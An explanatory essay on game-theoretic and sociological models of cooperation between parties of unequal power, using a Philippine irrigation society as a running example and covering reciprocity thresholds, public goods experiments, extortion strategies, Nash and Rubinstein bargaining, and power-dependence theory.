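# Modelling cooperation between actors of unequal power

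## What is the dispute, and what does "power" mean in it?

Economists, biologists, political scientists and philosophers use many of the same models to explain why parties with separate interests cooperate, even where each could gain by leaving the work to the rest. Many of these models come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that affect one another. A large family of models explains cooperation as exchange, in which each party helps because the others give something in return, or would stop giving if the help stopped. Critics object that this presumes rough equality. A strong enough party may need nothing from the weak and have no reason to fear them, and it may simply take or order what it wants. The dispute is over how far exchange can explain cooperation between unequal parties, and whether the cases it cannot explain are due to a fault in exchange models alone or in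 game theory as a whole.

### One channel, four descriptions

Suppose three farmers share an irrigation channel with a landowner who holds all the land. The farmers dug the channel and clear it before each planting, and in return each farms a plot. This arrangement is a simplified zanjera, a type of irrigation society in the Ilocos region of the northern Philippines. *The Zanjeras of Ilocos*, from the International Convention of Asia Scholars, traces these societies to Spanish times and describes how they provide landowners with water in exchange for land.

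In a model of reciprocity, each farmer turns up to clear silt from the channel because the others would stop coming if she stayed away, and the landowner lends the plots because the water would otherwise stop. A bargaining model explains how much land the farmers get for how much water by what each side would have if the deal fell through. In a model of command, one farmer holds the office of water master and decides whose field gets water on which day, and the others open their gates when told. In a model of punishment, people clear the channel because they are fined if they don't turn up.

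Real zanjeras fit all of these at once. The Inquirer's newspaper column *The ‘zanjeras’ of Ilocos Norte* lists elected officers, dues, and sanctions on members who deliberately skip canal maintenance. According to Arizona State University's SES Library, a collection of case studies, Zanjera Danum waters about 1,500 hectares of rice and has 32 sub-units, each with its own leaders, under two higher levels of organisation. The land there commonly belongs to people who live elsewhere, and irrigation leaders receive extra plots as pay, according to the SES Library.

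The four descriptions lead to different predictions if the landowner buys a pump and draws water straight from the river. If reciprocity held the arrangement together, the landowner now has no reason to lend the plots. If bargaining did, the plots shrink, because the landowner can do better than before without a deal. If the water master's authority did, the gates may go on opening and closing as before. If punishment did, the outcome depends on whether anybody can fine a landowner.

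### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff for each player from every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player prefers an outcome, which can include unselfish preferences and need not involve money. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own strategy.

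The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. De Luca (2023), in *Power Relations in Game Theory*, gives it these numbers, in years of prison, with player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 2 stays silent | Player 2 accuses |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 stays silent | −1, −1 | −6, 0 |
| Player 1 accuses | 0, −6 | −5, −5 |

Player 1 does better by accusing whether player 2 stays silent (0 rather than −1) or accuses (−5 rather than −6). The same is true for player 2, so both accuse and serve five years, though both would have preferred the one year they would have served if both had stayed silent. Clearing the channel is the same kind of problem if each farmer would rather stay home while the others dig, yet all prefer a clear channel to a blocked one. Any situation of this kind is called a social dilemma.

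Repetition can make cooperation possible. Suppose the same two players meet again after each round with probability w, the continuation probability, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. If both always cooperate, each gets −1 per round, for an expected total of −1/(1−w). A player who defects at the start gets 0 in that round and −5 in every later one, for an expected total of −5w/(1−w). Cooperating therefore does at least as well as defecting when w is at least 1/5. The threat of permanent defection is credible because once both players are defecting, neither gains by returning to cooperation alone. Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation, however, since permanent defection from the first round is also an equilibrium. The threat also depends on the wronged player's ability to lower the other's payoff from −1 to −5, so a victim who can't make the other worse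 off has no threat, however often the two meet.

An exchange model is a game in which the parties cooperate only because each gains from what the others give in return. Game theory covers much more than exchange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines it as the study of how agents' interacting choices produce outcomes, which are judged by the agents' own preferences and which none of them may have intended. That definition doesn't require a trade, fair or unfair, so it also covers a robbery, or an order that a subordinate may obey or ignore. An argument that exchange models fail under unequal power therefore need not be an argument against game theory.

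### Four meanings of power

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "power" to mean several things. Suppose a farmer on the channel earns ten sacks of rice a season and could earn the equivalent of four as a labourer in town.

Power can mean having a better outside option, which is what a party gets if there is no agreement. A landowner with other tenants waiting can cut the farmer's share from ten sacks to five and the farmer will probably stay, but she will leave if it is cut to three.

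Power can also mean control over another's results. In *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons*, Ostrom and Gardner (1993) study the inequality found in most irrigation systems between farmers near the water source and farmers far from it. A farmer near the source can leave the last field dry without owning more land or having anywhere better to go. Both sides often have some of this power, since the farmer near the source may need the other's labour to keep the channel open, and Ostrom and Gardner explore how bargaining over upkeep can benefit everyone. The side whose results depend less on the other's actions has more power.

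Coercive power is the ability to seize or to harm. The landowner sends armed men at harvest to take nine of the ten sacks and block the road to town. The farmer can then no longer leave to earn four sacks as a labourer.

Authority, finally, is a recognised right to decide what others will do, within certain limits. Even if the water master is the poorest of the four people on the channel, with no weapon and the driest field, the others open their gates when she tells them to.

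The same claim about power can be true under one meaning of the word and false under another. "The strong cannot push the weak below what they would have had alone" is true when power comes from an outside option, where the farmer never accepts less than four sacks, but false when it comes from coercion, which leaves her with one. Similarly, the water master's power vanishes once people stop recognising it, but the power of the farmer at the head of the channel does not, because the field stays where it is. Some uses of power, such as seizure, harm others, but a water master's timetable may save everybody's crop.

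The standard definitions, several of which De Luca collects, do not settle which meaning of power is in use. The most quoted is the political scientist Robert Dahl's, that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. All four meanings can satisfy this definition, so it does little to distinguish them. The economist Samuel Bowles offers a narrower test, under which A has power over B if A can move B in A's interest by imposing or threatening sanctions and B cannot do the same to A. The armed landowner meets this test, but the landowner who merely has other tenants waiting meets it only if refusing to renew the lease counts as a sanction. Randall Bartlett, another economist, counts any ability to alter another's welfare as power, so the head-end farmer has power even if she never thinks about the tail-end farmer.

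### The charge against exchange, and the charge against game theory

Political scientists had a version of this argument well before anyone applied it to AI. *The New Institutionalism* recounts that public choice theorists, who brought economic methods to the study of government, once separated a sphere of choice, where voluntary exchange made people better off, from a sphere of coercion, where the powerful extracted transfers from the rest. Later theorists applied the logic of exchange to government itself, explaining legislatures, agencies and even constitutions as arrangements that members keep because they all gain.

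Terry Moe, in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), attacked that extension. In a market, he argued, people who expect to lose from a deal can walk away, which guarantees that the deals that survive benefit everyone in them. The losers in a legislature can't walk away unless they leave the country. The members of the winning coalition cooperate with each other to impose an agency or a tax on people who never agreed to it. On the channel, the landowner and two of the farmers might strike a bargain that suits all three and reroutes the water around the fourth person's field. An exchange model of those three would describe their bargain accurately but leave out the fourth person's loss of water, which is the most important fact about the arrangement.

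Moe's central example is a robber who says "your money or your life". An economist can describe handing over the wallet as a voluntary choice, since the victim prefers losing it to dying, while common sense calls it coercion. Moe thinks both descriptions are valid but use different baselines. Handing over the wallet leaves the victim better off than refusing would, but worse off than before the robber arrived, and the robber has ruled out a return to that earlier situation. Moe finds the same structure in a case from the political scientist Lloyd Gruber. Gruber holds that Mexico would have preferred no trade agreement at all, but once the United States and Canada were set on one, Mexico could only join or stay outside. Moe concedes that other scholars may dispute the facts of that case, because the expected benefits are hard to calculate.

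Moe argues that exchange models give a one-sided and overly benign picture of institutions. He rejects the same charge against game theory, and thinks the picture can be corrected without new analytic tools because ordinary rational-choice theory can already represent a player who controls what others may choose from.

Kyoung-Cheol Kim (2021) made the wider charge in a discussion of AI. *Reflection of Hierarchical Relationship via Nuanced Conditioning of Game Theory Approach*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 4 June that year, responded to work by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that treated a problem in data analysis as a game. Kim welcomed the approach but argued, from organisation theory and public administration, that game theory does not fully capture hierarchical relationships and control. Large organisations pass authority down through ranks and divide work into specialised jobs. Their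 members cannot always revise the rules they work under, as players who adjust to one another as equals can. Kim added that no set of rules covers every situation, so subordinates, human or artificial, make decisions of their own, and those at the top lose perfect control.

Kim's own example, EigenGame, weakens his case, because its players are unequal by design and the game depends on that inequality. Gemp, McWilliams and colleagues designed the game in *EigenGame* (2020) for principal component analysis, which summarises a large data set by the few directions along which it varies most. Each direction is a player. The first player's payoff is the variation its direction captures, and every later player's payoff is the same quantity minus a penalty for overlapping with any player ahead of it. *Speeding up PCA with priming* (2021) notes that the first player can ignore the others. Gemp and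 colleagues had considered a symmetric objective, in which every player is penalised for overlaps, but rejected it because it ignored the natural ranking of the directions. They proved that, under mild conditions, the correct directions are the game's only strict equilibrium (up to a change of sign). In one test on synthetic data, the algorithm without the ordering recovered at most one of those directions.

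Part of Kim's objection still holds. The hierarchy in EigenGame consists only of control over results. The first player issues no orders, the second has no way to disobey, and the designers wrote the penalty into the payoffs, whereas people in an office can stall. Kim's conclusion is also milder than his premise. He calls the multi-agent, game-theoretic view plausibly the most valid approach for AI development and asks for hierarchy to be built into it. He expects this to require a theoretical breakthrough and offers no model of his own.

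In a comment under Kim's post, Justin Bullock, his co-author on earlier work, pointed him to a sympathetic piece by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. The piece, also from 2021, describes power dynamics as a blind or blurry spot in thinking about AI. Critch argued that the communities around LessWrong and effective altruism habitually studied one AI system serving one person or group, and avoided situations with many systems and many stakeholders, partly out of distaste for politics. People can neglect a subject that their tools handle well, so Critch could be right even if Kim's claim about game theory is wrong.

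The obvious reply to Kim is that games can have unequal players. De Luca cites the game theorist Steven Brams, who says that models without binding contracts usually assume players have equal influence on the outcome, but this is a convention among modellers and no theorem requires it. De Luca makes players unequal by letting one give weight to another's payoff. If player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma above cares as much about player 2's sentence as about their own, the equilibrium changes. Player 1 stays silent and player 2 accuses, so player 1 serves six years while player 2 goes free.

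He applies the method to four peasants who sell their labour to a landowner. He sets the wage at 20 minus the total hours they offer, and the minimum acceptable wage at 1. Free peasants each work 3.8 hours and gain about 14.4. If one submits, giving the landowner's interest 80 per cent of the weight in his decisions, he works 7 hours, the other three cut back to 3 each, and the wage drops from 4.8 to 4. The submissive peasant then gains 21 and the others 9 each. Each peasant can therefore gain by submitting, but if all four do, the wage falls to 1.6 and each gains less than 3.

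De Luca uses standard methods to solve a game with a steep hierarchy. But he deliberately takes the weights as given, and his landowner never makes a decision. A peasant might obey because he gains from it, because he is afraid, or because he thinks the landowner has the right to command. Only the first is exchange, but the model works the same way in all three cases.

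## Does reciprocity still work when one side is stronger?

In an exchange model, a weak party can influence a strong one only by withholding help, and that help may be too little to matter. Reciprocity can still work between unequal parties, though. Models of repeated games give thresholds of inequality below which cooperation can survive, and some kinds of inequality even make it more stable.

### The help a weaker partner can withdraw

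*Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) models two players who decide in every round whether to help each other. Helping reduces the helper's payoff by c. The help is worth b to the partner if the players are equal. If they are unequal, the stronger player's help is worth (1+a)b and the weaker player's (1−a)b, where a measures the gap in power on a scale from 0 to 1. Power here means control over the other player's payoff. For example, a farmer may depend on a landowner's plot for food, while one farmer's morning of digging makes little difference to the landowner. Neither player can seize anything, and both get nothing if neither helps.

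Suppose both players start by helping and then copy whatever the partner did in the previous round, a strategy that game theorists call tit-for-tat. The stronger player then receives (1−a)b and pays c in every round, for an expected total of ((1−a)b − c)/(1−w), where w is again the continuation probability. If she never helps, she receives (1−a)b once and nothing afterwards, because her partner stops too. Helping is at least as good for her when

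w ≥ c / ((1−a)b)

The weaker player's threshold is c/((1+a)b). It is the lower of the two, so the stronger player's threshold decides whether cooperation can last. With b = 3 and c = 1, the numbers are:

| Power gap a | Stronger player receives | Weaker player receives | Stronger player's threshold | Weaker player's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 3.75 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
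| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |

Cooperation is out of reach from a = 2/3 on, because a continuation probability of 1 would mean a game that never ends. At a = 0.5 both players gain from helping each other, and the stronger one refuses only if another meeting is too unlikely. At a = 2/3 she gains 1 from being helped and loses 1 by helping, so even endless cooperation earns her nothing, and with a wider gap she would be better off if nobody helped. The game is then no longer a social dilemma, because one of the players doesn't prefer joint cooperation to none. The pair still gains 4 a round, as two equals would, but at a = 2/3 the weaker player gets all of it.

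The stronger player in this model therefore earns less from cooperation than the weaker one. At a = 0.5, she earns 0.5 a round and her partner earns 3.5. The model fits a patron whose clients have little to offer in return, but not an employer who keeps most of what the staff produce.

Colnaghi and colleagues find the same threshold, and show that universal refusal is also stable at every level of a and w. They also studied populations in which each individual is sometimes the stronger partner and sometimes the weaker, and can adjust its behaviour to its role. In the game above, adjusting almost never gave an advantage. In their calculations for finite populations, selection favoured either players who reciprocated with everybody or players who helped nobody, depending on how likely another meeting was.

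The outcome was different in the snowdrift game, in which two drivers need a blocked road cleared. One can do all the digging, or each can do half. Each would rather leave the work to the other, but would dig alone rather than stay stuck. When repeat meetings were unlikely, the most successful players reciprocated with equals and with stronger partners but left the work to weaker ones. A weaker player can accept this because the open road is worth more to her than the effort of digging, and because she will be the stronger partner on another day. A farmer whose position never changes has only the first reason. In both games, cooperation became rarer as the gap in power grew.

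Colnaghi and colleagues review earlier experiments with people, which mostly support the same conclusion. Players cooperated less in unequal prisoner's dilemmas than in equal ones, and those with less to gain from cooperating were more tempted to defect. Those with more to gain were more willing to start cooperating and slower to defect in response to a defection. In one experiment, information about the payoffs reduced cooperation in unequal games and increased it in equal ones. But Colnaghi and colleagues caution that other sources of power may have different effects. Their model also leaves out mistakes, and apart from one supplementary check, it compares only tit-for-tat with constant refusal to cooperate.

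### Large holdings and leverage

People can also be unequal in what they own and in how well they use it. Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019), in *Social dilemmas among unequals*, study both with a public goods game. Each of n players receives an endowment in every round and decides what fraction of it to put into a common pot. Each contribution grows according to its owner's productivity, and the players divide the result equally. Player i's payoff for the round is

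u_i = (1/n) Σ_j r_j e_j x_j + (1 − x_i) e_i

where e is a player's endowment, x the fraction contributed and r the productivity. The first term is the player's share of the pot and the second is what she kept. Productivity lies between 1 and n, so every contribution adds to the group's total but returns its owner less than she put in.

If the players meet only once, nobody contributes. Suppose instead that they meet repeatedly and answer anything less than full contribution with permanent defection, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who stops contributing saves (1 − r_i/n)e_i in the current round and in every later one. From the next round on, she also loses her share of what the others would have put in. Full contribution can last only if, for every player with an endowment,

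(w/n) Σ_{j≠i} r_j e_j ≥ (1 − r_i/n) e_i

Hauser and colleagues proved that if this unforgiving strategy can't sustain full contribution, no other strategies can.

Two players hold 100 units between them, and each has a productivity of 1.6. A contributed unit becomes 1.6 and returns 0.8 to each player, so the contributor loses 0.2. With 50 units each, a player who defects saves 10 a round but loses 40 a round once the other stops contributing, so full contribution requires a continuation probability of at least 10/40, or 0.25. With a 75/25 split, the larger holder saves 15 and loses 20, which raises its threshold to 0.75. The smaller holder saves 5 and loses 60, so its threshold is only 0.08. With a 90/10 split, the larger holder saves 18 and loses 8, so no continuation probability is high enough to sustain full contribution.

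When productivities are equal, the largest holder is always the first to defect. She saves the most by keeping her endowment, and the others have the least to withdraw in reply, which Hauser and colleagues describe as a lack of leverage. Her endowment is also her outside option, because she keeps it if nobody contributes. In the 90/10 case, the full pot would give each player 80, but she has 90 without it. Reciprocity fails here, as it does with the stronger player beyond a = 2/3, because full cooperation on these terms would leave her worse off than no cooperation.

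Smaller contributions can survive, however. *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas* (Hübner, Staab and colleagues, 2024) derives a more general condition that also covers players who give only part of what they have. For the 90/10 pair, it implies that the larger holder will contribute up to 4w times as much as the smaller one. At w = 0.9, she can put in 36 of her 90 units in return for her partner's 10. That raises her payoff only from 90 to 90.8, while her partner's rises from 10 to 36.8. Together they earn 127.6, against 160 if both gave everything. The stronger player will therefore give less when the weaker has less to withdraw, but her contribution does not suddenly drop to zero.

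The helping game also has a sharp cut-off partly because players must either help fully or not at all. If a stronger player could give half as much help at half the cost, then at a = 2/3 it would have reason to do so whenever w is at least 0.5.

When one player is more productive, giving her a larger share than her partner can make cooperation easier to sustain than an equal split. Suppose the productivities are 1.9 and 1.3. For each unit the more productive player contributes, she loses only 0.05 and her partner gains 0.95. For each unit he contributes, he loses 0.35 and she gains 0.65. If each holds 50, he is more tempted to defect, and the threshold is 0.37. If she holds 75, he gains less by defecting and she can retaliate more strongly, so the threshold falls to 0.23 and is now set by her temptation to defect. If he holds 75, he would save 26.25 a round by defecting and lose only 23.75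 when she retaliates, so full contribution can't be sustained.

Hauser and colleagues tested these cases with 436 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They paired the participants and assigned each pair to one of five treatments. Both players knew each other's endowment and productivity, and saw each other's contribution after every round. The game lasted at least 20 rounds, and from then on each round had a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another. 203 pairs finished the game. In the table, the surplus is the amount by which a pair's payoffs exceeded its endowments, as a percentage of those endowments.

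| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Threshold for full contribution | Average contribution | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full equality | 50 / 50 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Unequal endowments | 75 / 25 | 1.6 / 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| Unequal productivities | 50 / 50 | 1.9 / 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| More productive player holds more | 75 / 25 | 1.9 / 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
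| More productive player holds less | 25 / 75 | 1.9 / 1.3 | none | 45.5% | 23.1% |

Contributions were low in the two treatments with the highest thresholds and high in the other three. When the more productive player held 75 units, both players gave nearly the same share of their endowments, so she put in about three times as many units as her partner. When she held only 25, she gave 62.9 per cent of her endowment and her richer partner gave 39.7 per cent of his. In 12.4 per cent of those rounds, both put in exactly 25 units, which was everything she had and a third of what he had. Matching her contribution may have looked fair to the richer player, but it left much of the possible gain unrealised.

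The treatment in which only endowments were unequal is harder to explain with the threshold. Players knew that the first 20 rounds were certain, so for most of the game the chance of another round was well above 0.75, yet contributions still dropped. A likely reason is that people make mistakes, and under permanent retaliation one mistake ends all cooperation. In simulations with occasional errors, Hauser and colleagues found that cooperation took hold where a more forgiving strategy, win-stay lose-shift, was an equilibrium. A player using it contributes everything after a round in which all gave the same share, and nothing otherwise, so the penalty for a breach is one round without cooperation. That penalty is too small to deter a player who holds 75 of the 100 units at equal productivity. Withholding once gains her 15 units (95 instead of 80), and she loses only 5 in the next round (75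 instead of 80). When players make mistakes, cooperation therefore requires more equality than the basic threshold suggests.

In an earlier experiment with groups of three, van Gerwen and colleagues found no difference between giving the productivity advantage to well-endowed and to poorly endowed players. Hauser and colleagues suggest that reciprocity had too little time to work, because the experiment lasted only six rounds and players knew when it would end. They also note that the instructions presented the advantage as training from an employer, which may have encouraged the recipients to give more. Both explanations are plausible. If the first is right, the benefit of matching wealth to productivity depends on long relationships.

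Dividing endowments also involves a trade-off between stability and total income. Hübner and colleagues distinguish between the split that allows full cooperation at the lowest continuation probability (the chance that the players meet again) and the split that produces the most when everyone cooperates. For productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the first split, by their formulas, is about 69 units for the more productive player and 31 for the other. Full cooperation then needs a continuation probability of only 0.17 and yields about 171 in total. If the continuation probability is 0.5, the most productive split that still allows full cooperation is about 87 to 13, which yields 182, but any fall in that probability then ends full cooperation.

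Hübner and colleagues proved that whenever the two splits differ, the more productive one is also more unequal. It sometimes gives the least productive players nothing, whereas the most stable split always gives everyone something. If the group grows while productivities stay the same, the most stable split approaches equality.

These calculations assume that a planner can hand out endowments, but in most disputes about power, somebody already owns them. The less productive player who holds 75 units can have 75 on his own. If he passed 50 units to his partner each round and both then contributed everything, he would earn 87.5. But if she kept those 50 units, he would be left with 25 for that round. A strong party may therefore refuse an arrangement that benefits everyone, because it would have to give up its strength first.

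### Leaving a partner, and replacing one

The only sanction discussed so far is to stop helping the same partner. People can sometimes pay to punish a partner directly, as in the experiment in *Power Asymmetries and Punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma with Variable Cooperative Investment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2016). They can also switch to another partner.

*Avoiding the Bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) asks whether that second possibility can restrain the strong. In its game, players compete for a resource, each acting as either a "hawk", who fights for it, or a "dove", who gives way. In the main example, a dove who meets a hawk gets 0.4, and two doves get 0.6 each. Two hawks normally get the worst payoff, but the higher-ranked one receives a bonus f, which can be as large as the best payoff in the game. Players know whether they are hosting or visiting, so they can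 avoid fights by following a convention, such as visitors taking the resource and hosts yielding. Cooperation here means yielding according to such a convention, and nobody contributes to a common good.

When players met at random, the convention survived moderate inequality. The highest-ranked player abandoned it once f reached 0.4, because the payoff from fighting was then at least as high as the payoff from yielding. In a population of twenty, the convention collapsed for everyone near f = 0.7, leaving the top half of the ranking always fighting and the bottom half always yielding.

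Partner choice prevented that collapse. Foley and colleagues let simulated players learn from their payoffs both whom to visit and how to behave. Even at the largest values of f, most players kept to the convention, and those who always fought never made up more than about a fifth of the population. Nobody visited the top-ranked bully, and this required no coalition or agreement among the others. In another version, a player's rank depended on accumulated payoffs. Good partners became popular and rose in rank, then turned aggressive, lost their visitors and eventually lost their rank. Over the long run, this cycle eliminated the inequality.

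Avoiding a bully gives players only partial protection, because he still visits them and they yield when he does. A pecking order also remains, since players learn to visit those they outrank. A bully loses power through isolation only in the version of the model where power comes from payoffs that other people help to supply. A farmer at the head of an irrigation channel, by contrast, keeps her position however few neighbours deal with her.

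Partner choice can also strengthen the stronger side, if only that side has it. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) used a model and an experiment to study games in which one player could replace a partner and the other could not. They found that players readily adopted extortionate strategies, which reciprocate in a way that gives the extortioner a fixed, outsized share of the gains.

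Suppose, for example, that in the helping game with equal power, b = 3 and c = 1, one player never helps after a refusal and helps with probability 5/7 after being helped. Over a long game she will help 5/7 as often as her partner does. If he always helps, he earns 3 × 5/7 − 1, or 8/7 a round, and she earns 3 − 5/7, or 16/7. If he helps less often, both payoffs fall in the same proportion, so a partner who cares only about his own payoff will always help, even though she earns twice as much. He still does better than he would with no cooperation, so an exchange model can explain why the arrangement lasts.

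He can resist, because each time he holds back, she loses twice as much as he does. In Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, people resisted extortioners this way. They refused to cooperate fully, which lowered their own earnings but lowered the extortioners' more. The extortioners outscored each of their human opponents but earned less than players who used a generous strategy. This defence depends on the extortioner having to keep dealing with the same person. If she can replace him, he may lose everything he earned from the relationship, and she may lose very little.

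Like unequal power, a reward for outscoring one's partner can encourage extortion. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) describes an experiment in which students with equal power played 49 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, some with a bonus for outscoring their partner. The bonus made extortion harder for partners to discipline.

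A repeated game can also be unequal from the start, with mutual cooperation giving one player her best possible payoff while the other can aim higher. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (2021) studied such a game. Extortionate players in the latter position drew more cooperation from their partners when the partners could observe how likely they were to cooperate, provided they cooperated more than 75 per cent of the time in one version of the experiment and more than 50 per cent in another. The paper compares the situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or refuse. In this comparison, the better-placed player's rate of cooperation is an offer about how to share the gains.

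## How do bargaining models represent unequal power?

Bargaining models predict the terms on which parties will cooperate, whereas most models of reciprocity fix those terms in advance and test whether both sides will keep to them. In bargaining models, a stronger party gets a larger share, and its strength may come from a better outside option, greater patience or a wider choice of partners.

### Splitting the gains

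Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who could collaborate in several ways and asked how much each should expect to gain. Let u₁ and u₂ be their payoffs from an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ their outside options. Nash's solution is the agreement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

Nash derived this rule from conditions that a reasonable solution should meet. No other available agreement may be better for both people. If their situations are identical, they get the same payoff. The chosen agreement stays the same if other agreements are ruled out, or if either person's payoffs are measured on a different scale. Nash proved that only the product rule satisfies all of these conditions.

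Suppose two parties divide 100 units, each cares only about how many it gets, and the first gets x. If both would get nothing without a deal, the product of their gains from the deal is x(100 − x), which is largest at x = 50. If the first party could get 40 without a deal and the second nothing, the product becomes (x − 40)(100 − x), which is largest at x = 70. The first party then gets its 40 plus half of the 60 that the deal adds, and the second gets the other 30.

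Here the split depends only on the difference between the parties' outside options. If both could get 40 alone, they would again split the total equally. Each extra unit in one party's outside option raises its share by half a unit, which is why a landowner who buys a pump can lend smaller plots. A party that could get all 100 alone has no reason to bargain, which is a problem for philosophers such as David Gauthier who derive moral rules from a rational bargain.

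Poverty can weaken a bargainer even when outside options are equal. Suppose both outside options are zero, but the second party needs the first few units far more than later ones, so its payoff is the square root of what it receives. The first party's share then rises from 50 to about 67.

In Nash's example, two people, Bill and Jack, barter small possessions. Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. On the scales Nash chose, Bill gains 12 and Jack 5. If they could also use money, and the same numbers measured each item's monetary value to them, they would choose the exchange with the largest total gain and split that gain equally. Bill would keep the ball, which he values more than Jack does, and pay Jack enough for each to gain 9.

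Nash assumed that the two people were equally skilled at bargaining. A common extension drops this assumption by giving the parties weights, so that they maximise

(u₁ − d₁)^α (u₂ − d₂)^(1−α)

where α lies between 0 and 1. When they divide 100 units, the first party gets its outside option plus a fraction α of what the deal adds. With outside options of 40 and 0 and α = 2/3, it gets 80.

The bargaining weight describes an advantage without explaining it. A 70/30 split could result from equal weights and outside options of 40 and 0, or from outside options of zero and a weight of 0.7 for the first party. If the first party lost its alternative, the split would return to 50/50 in the first case and stay the same in the second. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, proposes a model that explains why equal splits are common and can also include a measure of bargaining strength. In his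 model, being tough risks a breakdown, and the party with the larger share has less reason to be tough because it would lose more.

### Patience

*Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) explained unequal shares by modelling the negotiation itself. One player proposes a division, and the other accepts it or makes a counteroffer. They continue until somebody accepts. A share received one round later is worth only a fraction of the same share today. This fraction is d₁ for the first player and d₂ for the second (these symbols no longer denote outside options), and it is higher for a more patient player.

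Let x be the share the first player gets when she proposes, and y the share the second player gets when he does. She needs to offer him only what waiting would be worth to him, so 1 − x = d₂y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = d₁x. Solving the two equations gives

x = (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂)

Two players with fractions of 0.9 split 100 units about 53 to 47, with the larger share going to whoever proposes first. If the second player's fraction is 0.8, the first player gets about 71 when she proposes first and 64 when he does. As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of proposing first disappears and her share approaches 68. The weighted Nash formula gives the same result with outside options of zero and α = 0.68, so the weight here comes from the difference in patience.

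Power can also depend on very small differences. Rubinstein considered players who each lose a fixed amount for every round of delay. If the first player loses 1 unit a round and the second loses 2, the first gets all 100. If the losses are the other way round, the first gets only 1. The player who loses less per round can always hold out one round longer.

The alternating-offers model also shows that an outside option can matter less than Nash's formula implies. Suppose both players are equally and almost perfectly patient, and one could receive 40 by leaving for good. She would get about 50 by staying, so her threat to leave isn't credible and the split remains equal. If she could get 60 by leaving, the other player would have to give her 60. The 70/30 split applies if she can instead live as well during the negotiation as 40 units would allow. A landowner who can sell the land for 40 therefore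 has less bargaining power than one who collects a comparable income from other tenants during the talks.

People don't bargain exactly as Rubinstein's players do. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal costs of delay and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. A model in which players adjusted short-sightedly from one period to the next predicted the direction in which opening proposals moved, but it explained how far they moved only when it included a bias towards refusing unfair offers.

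### Dependence, and what the weaker side can do about it

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, approached the same subject from sociology. He objected to describing a person as powerful without saying over whom, because someone may dominate one person and defer to another. In his theory, A's power over B is the amount of resistance by B that A could overcome, and it equals B's dependence on A:

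P_ab = D_ba

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A can provide, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. For example, an employee with other job offers depends less on her current employer. Nash's outside options represent the second influence. Emerson did not specify how the two influences combine, so his theory predicts the direction of a change but not how 100 units would be divided.

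Equal power does not mean little power. Two close friends may depend on each other heavily and equally, and each can then exert great influence over the other. When dependence is unequal, Emerson expected the stronger side to make demands, and those demands to prompt changes that reduce the imbalance. He derived four such changes from his equations, and each has a counterpart on the irrigation channel:

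- The farmers come to want the landowner's plots less, perhaps because they give up farming.
- They find another source of land.
- They make the landowner want more of what they provide, for instance by giving him honour and rank.
- They act together, so that he can no longer replace one farmer with another.

In Emerson's account, the third change also explains why groups have ranks. The members a group values most are often welcome elsewhere, so they depend on it least and are the first to leave. Prestige or extra pay gives them a reason to stay. The extra plots that zanjera leaders receive could serve this purpose.

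Weaker parties may also change their values so that obedience hurts less. Emerson called this cost reduction and stressed that it leaves the imbalance in place. Someone who no longer minds an old demand is still exposed to new ones. A peaceful relationship is therefore poor evidence of equal power.

Emerson used the fourth change to explain authority, which he treated as power that a coalition both grants and limits. A dean can make a lecturer hand in grades on time because the rest of the faculty supports the demand. But if the dean ordered the lecturer to polish his car, the faculty would side with the lecturer.

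### Position in a network

Emerson's theory implies that a person's bargaining strength can depend on relationships between other people. In one example, five people are arranged in a row, and each can trade only with their immediate neighbours. Any two neighbours can divide 24 points if they agree, but each person can make only one deal per round, so at least one person must go without a deal.

Suppose the second person has agreed to split the points 12 and 12 with the first, and the fourth has made the same deal with the fifth. The third person is left with nothing, so he offers the second person 13 and keeps 11. The first person now has to offer more or get nothing. If this bidding continues, the second and fourth people end up with nearly all the points. The third person also has two neighbours, but this helps him little because each of them can deal with someone at the end of the row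 instead.

In laboratory experiments published in 1983, Karen Cook, Emerson and colleagues used a network built around such a row. People in the second and fourth positions gained power over the person in the middle, although standard measures of centrality ranked the middle position highest. In an earlier experiment, from 1978, Cook and Emerson found that people in strong positions obtained better terms without knowing their positions were strong. Loyalty to familiar partners and concern for fairness limited how far they exploited the advantage.

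These results support the claim that position alone can produce unequal terms, because the experimenters assigned the positions. The results also depend on the rules of trade. If everyone could make two deals a round, the person in the middle could trade with both neighbours and nobody would be left without a deal, so the bidding would stop.

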